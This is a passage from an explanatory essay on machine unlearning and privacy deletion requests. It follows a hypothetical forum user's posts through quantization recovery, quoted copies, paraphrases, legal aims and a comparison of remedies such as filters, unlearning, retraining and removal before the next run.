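Some unlearned models recover the text later. One cause is quantization, a form of compression that stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. For example, if the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3. If unlearning had first moved the weight to 0.34, it would still become 0.3, and the change would be lost. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that methods designed to limit damage to the model make small changes like this, which often don't survive when each weight has only four bits. Eight bits preserve them better. The forgetting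 produced by gradient ascent survived even four-bit compression, but mainly because the method had already damaged the model so much.

People often compress downloaded models to run them on their own computers, so this could bring back Denise's posts without anyone trying to find them.

Further training can have a similar effect. Researchers have trained models on unrelated, harmless text and recovered knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. This fits Zhang and Mireshghallah's finding that training on trivia questions made a model leak more email addresses.

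Compression does less to undo newer unlearning methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested one on the MUSE news articles. After four-bit compression, the model's score for answering questions about forgotten articles rose by 9.43 points to 28.80, still below the 33.1 scored by Lee and colleagues' retrained model. *KUDA* also reports little recovery, with some loss of general ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes another method whose results stay close to the uncompressed model's. Compression is therefore no longer a good argument against unlearning in general. But these tests cover known weaknesses and known articles, so passing them doesn't prove that the text is gone.

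### Denise's 400 posts

Suppose Denise wrote 400 posts on her forum over the years, and other members quoted each one in an average of 1.5 replies. That leaves

400 × 1.5 = 600 copies

under other people's names. A developer that searches for her username finds 400 of the 1,000 copies, or 40%. If it unlearns those, the other 600 remain in the corpus, and some may even be in the retain set. The software would then be raising the error on her words in one place and lowering it on the same words in another.

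Retraining has the same problem. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. When they deleted only exact matches of those passages from the corpus and trained again, the new models still completed up to 40% of them. Every surviving passage they looked up had near-copies that the search had missed. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared five tokens in a row with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%, much of it predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

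The stricter rule would catch most of the 600 quotations. But five tokens is about the length of "thank you for your reply", so applying the rule to everything in 400 posts would also delete a lot of text by other people. A developer could look for longer matches and have a person or program check the doubtful ones.

It would then have to decide what to do with the replies. Putting all 600 in the forget set would also remove the words of other members, who never asked for that. Cutting only the quoted lines would respect those members but miss paraphrases such as "I'm sorry you had to stop the injections". In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on a set of questions and answers, along with 50 rewordings of each. After unlearning an original, the models could usually still answer from the rewordings.

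A forget set can also be too large. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that asking a model to forget things it had never memorized made unlearning unstable and reduced the model's general performance. The model has probably memorized few of Denise's posts, so submitting all 400 might do more harm than submitting ten. Small gaps in the text seem to matter less. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that hiding up to about 30% of the forget text made little difference, but this may not apply when complete copies of the text remain elsewhere in the corpus.

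If Denise no longer has her posts, a developer could build the forget set from the model's statements about her, as *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes. The method worked about as well even when many of those statements were false. It might help someone the model can describe when given their name, but it would not find an anonymous post.

Facts that other people also posted are the hardest case. If Denise and two hundred other patients all reported that a drug gave them a fever, a model retrained without her posts would still learn that it can cause fever. Under the formal definition, the unlearned model should therefore retain that fact too. This seems right, because the other patients didn't ask for their posts to be forgotten. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) identifies text closely related to the forgotten posts as the part of the retain set that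 unlearning is most likely to damage.

But suppose a friend on the forum wrote, in her own words, that Denise had hidden her illness from her employer. Retraining without Denise's posts would also leave that information in the model. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure of unlearning, even after full retraining, but the retrained model meets the formal definition, which only requires removing the influence of the documents in the forget set. To remove the fact itself, Denise would have to ask for her friend's post to be included in that set too.

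### Does unlearning do what the law asks?

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people use "unlearning" for two different aims: removal, which means that a text has no influence on the weights, and suppression, which means that the model's answers do not reveal it. Achieving one does not guarantee the other.

An output filter can hide Denise's posts while the weights still contain them, so it probably doesn't satisfy a law that requires the removal of her data. Even a model retrained without her posts could reveal her illness. If a user typed in details about her that match those of other patients, the model might correctly infer the rest from what it learned about those patients. Bogen and colleagues add that unlearning cannot control what people do with a model's answers, and that it often damages knowledge that was meant to be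 kept.

The paper recommends choosing a remedy based on the complaint. If Denise objects that nobody asked for her consent, suppression is the wrong remedy, because the developer is still using her posts. If Ruth only wants strangers to stop getting her telephone number, suppression may be enough. This advice is the most useful part of the paper for old posts, since their authors' complaints differ so much.

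They also doubt that the technology will improve much soon and tell policymakers not to treat unlearning as a general way to comply with the law. Many of the paper's writers worked at Google or Microsoft, which would have to pay for stricter deletion, but others were academics, including several law professors.

The best reply is that an imperfect method may be good enough for some laws, as Bogen and colleagues concede, because courts and regulators often require only reasonable efforts. For example, European regulators ask whether personal data is likely to come out of a model, and unlearning can lower that likelihood. For a model already in use, the realistic alternative to unlearning is often to do nothing.

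Some of the mismatches are also weaker objections than they seem. No deletion law expects a developer to control everything people later do with a model's answers. A retrained model could still infer Denise's diagnosis, which matters if she wants secrecy but not if she objects to the use of her posts without consent. The 2026 results on compression suggest that the paper's view of technical progress was too pessimistic, at least on that problem.

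These replies justify using unlearning to reduce a risk, but not telling Denise that her posts are gone. A developer that has used an approximate method can honestly say that it made the text harder to extract and describe the tests it ran, but it cannot support a claim that the text was deleted.

### Removing posts before the next model

Developers regularly train new models anyway. If they delete Denise's posts from the corpus before the next run, they get the benefit of retraining for little more than the cost of finding the text:

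| Method | Extra cost | What Denise can rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Low | The developer's own chatbot won't show the details it blocks | The weights are unchanged |
| Approximate unlearning | Much less than retraining | The text is harder to extract | It may come back, and the model may get worse |
| Sharded training | Retraining of the affected shards | The listed copies no longer influence the model | The developer must plan it before training |
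| Immediate full retraining | An entire training run | The listed copies no longer influence the model | Too expensive for one request |
| Removal before the next run | Searching and deleting | The listed copies never influence the next model | The old model stays in use until then |

For most old posts, the last option seems best. It protects people without damaging the model, and an auditor can check whether a passage is in the corpus far more easily than whether it is in the weights. In the meantime, a developer could add a filter for anything urgent, such as a telephone number or address.

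This works only if the new model starts from fresh weights. If the developer saves money by continuing from the old ones, the new model starts from weights that Denise's posts have already influenced.

The next crawl may collect the same 600 replies from another archive, so the developer would have to keep a record of what it removed and check every new corpus against it. It could store codes computed from short passages instead of the posts themselves, but it would still have to keep some information about Denise to continue excluding her posts.
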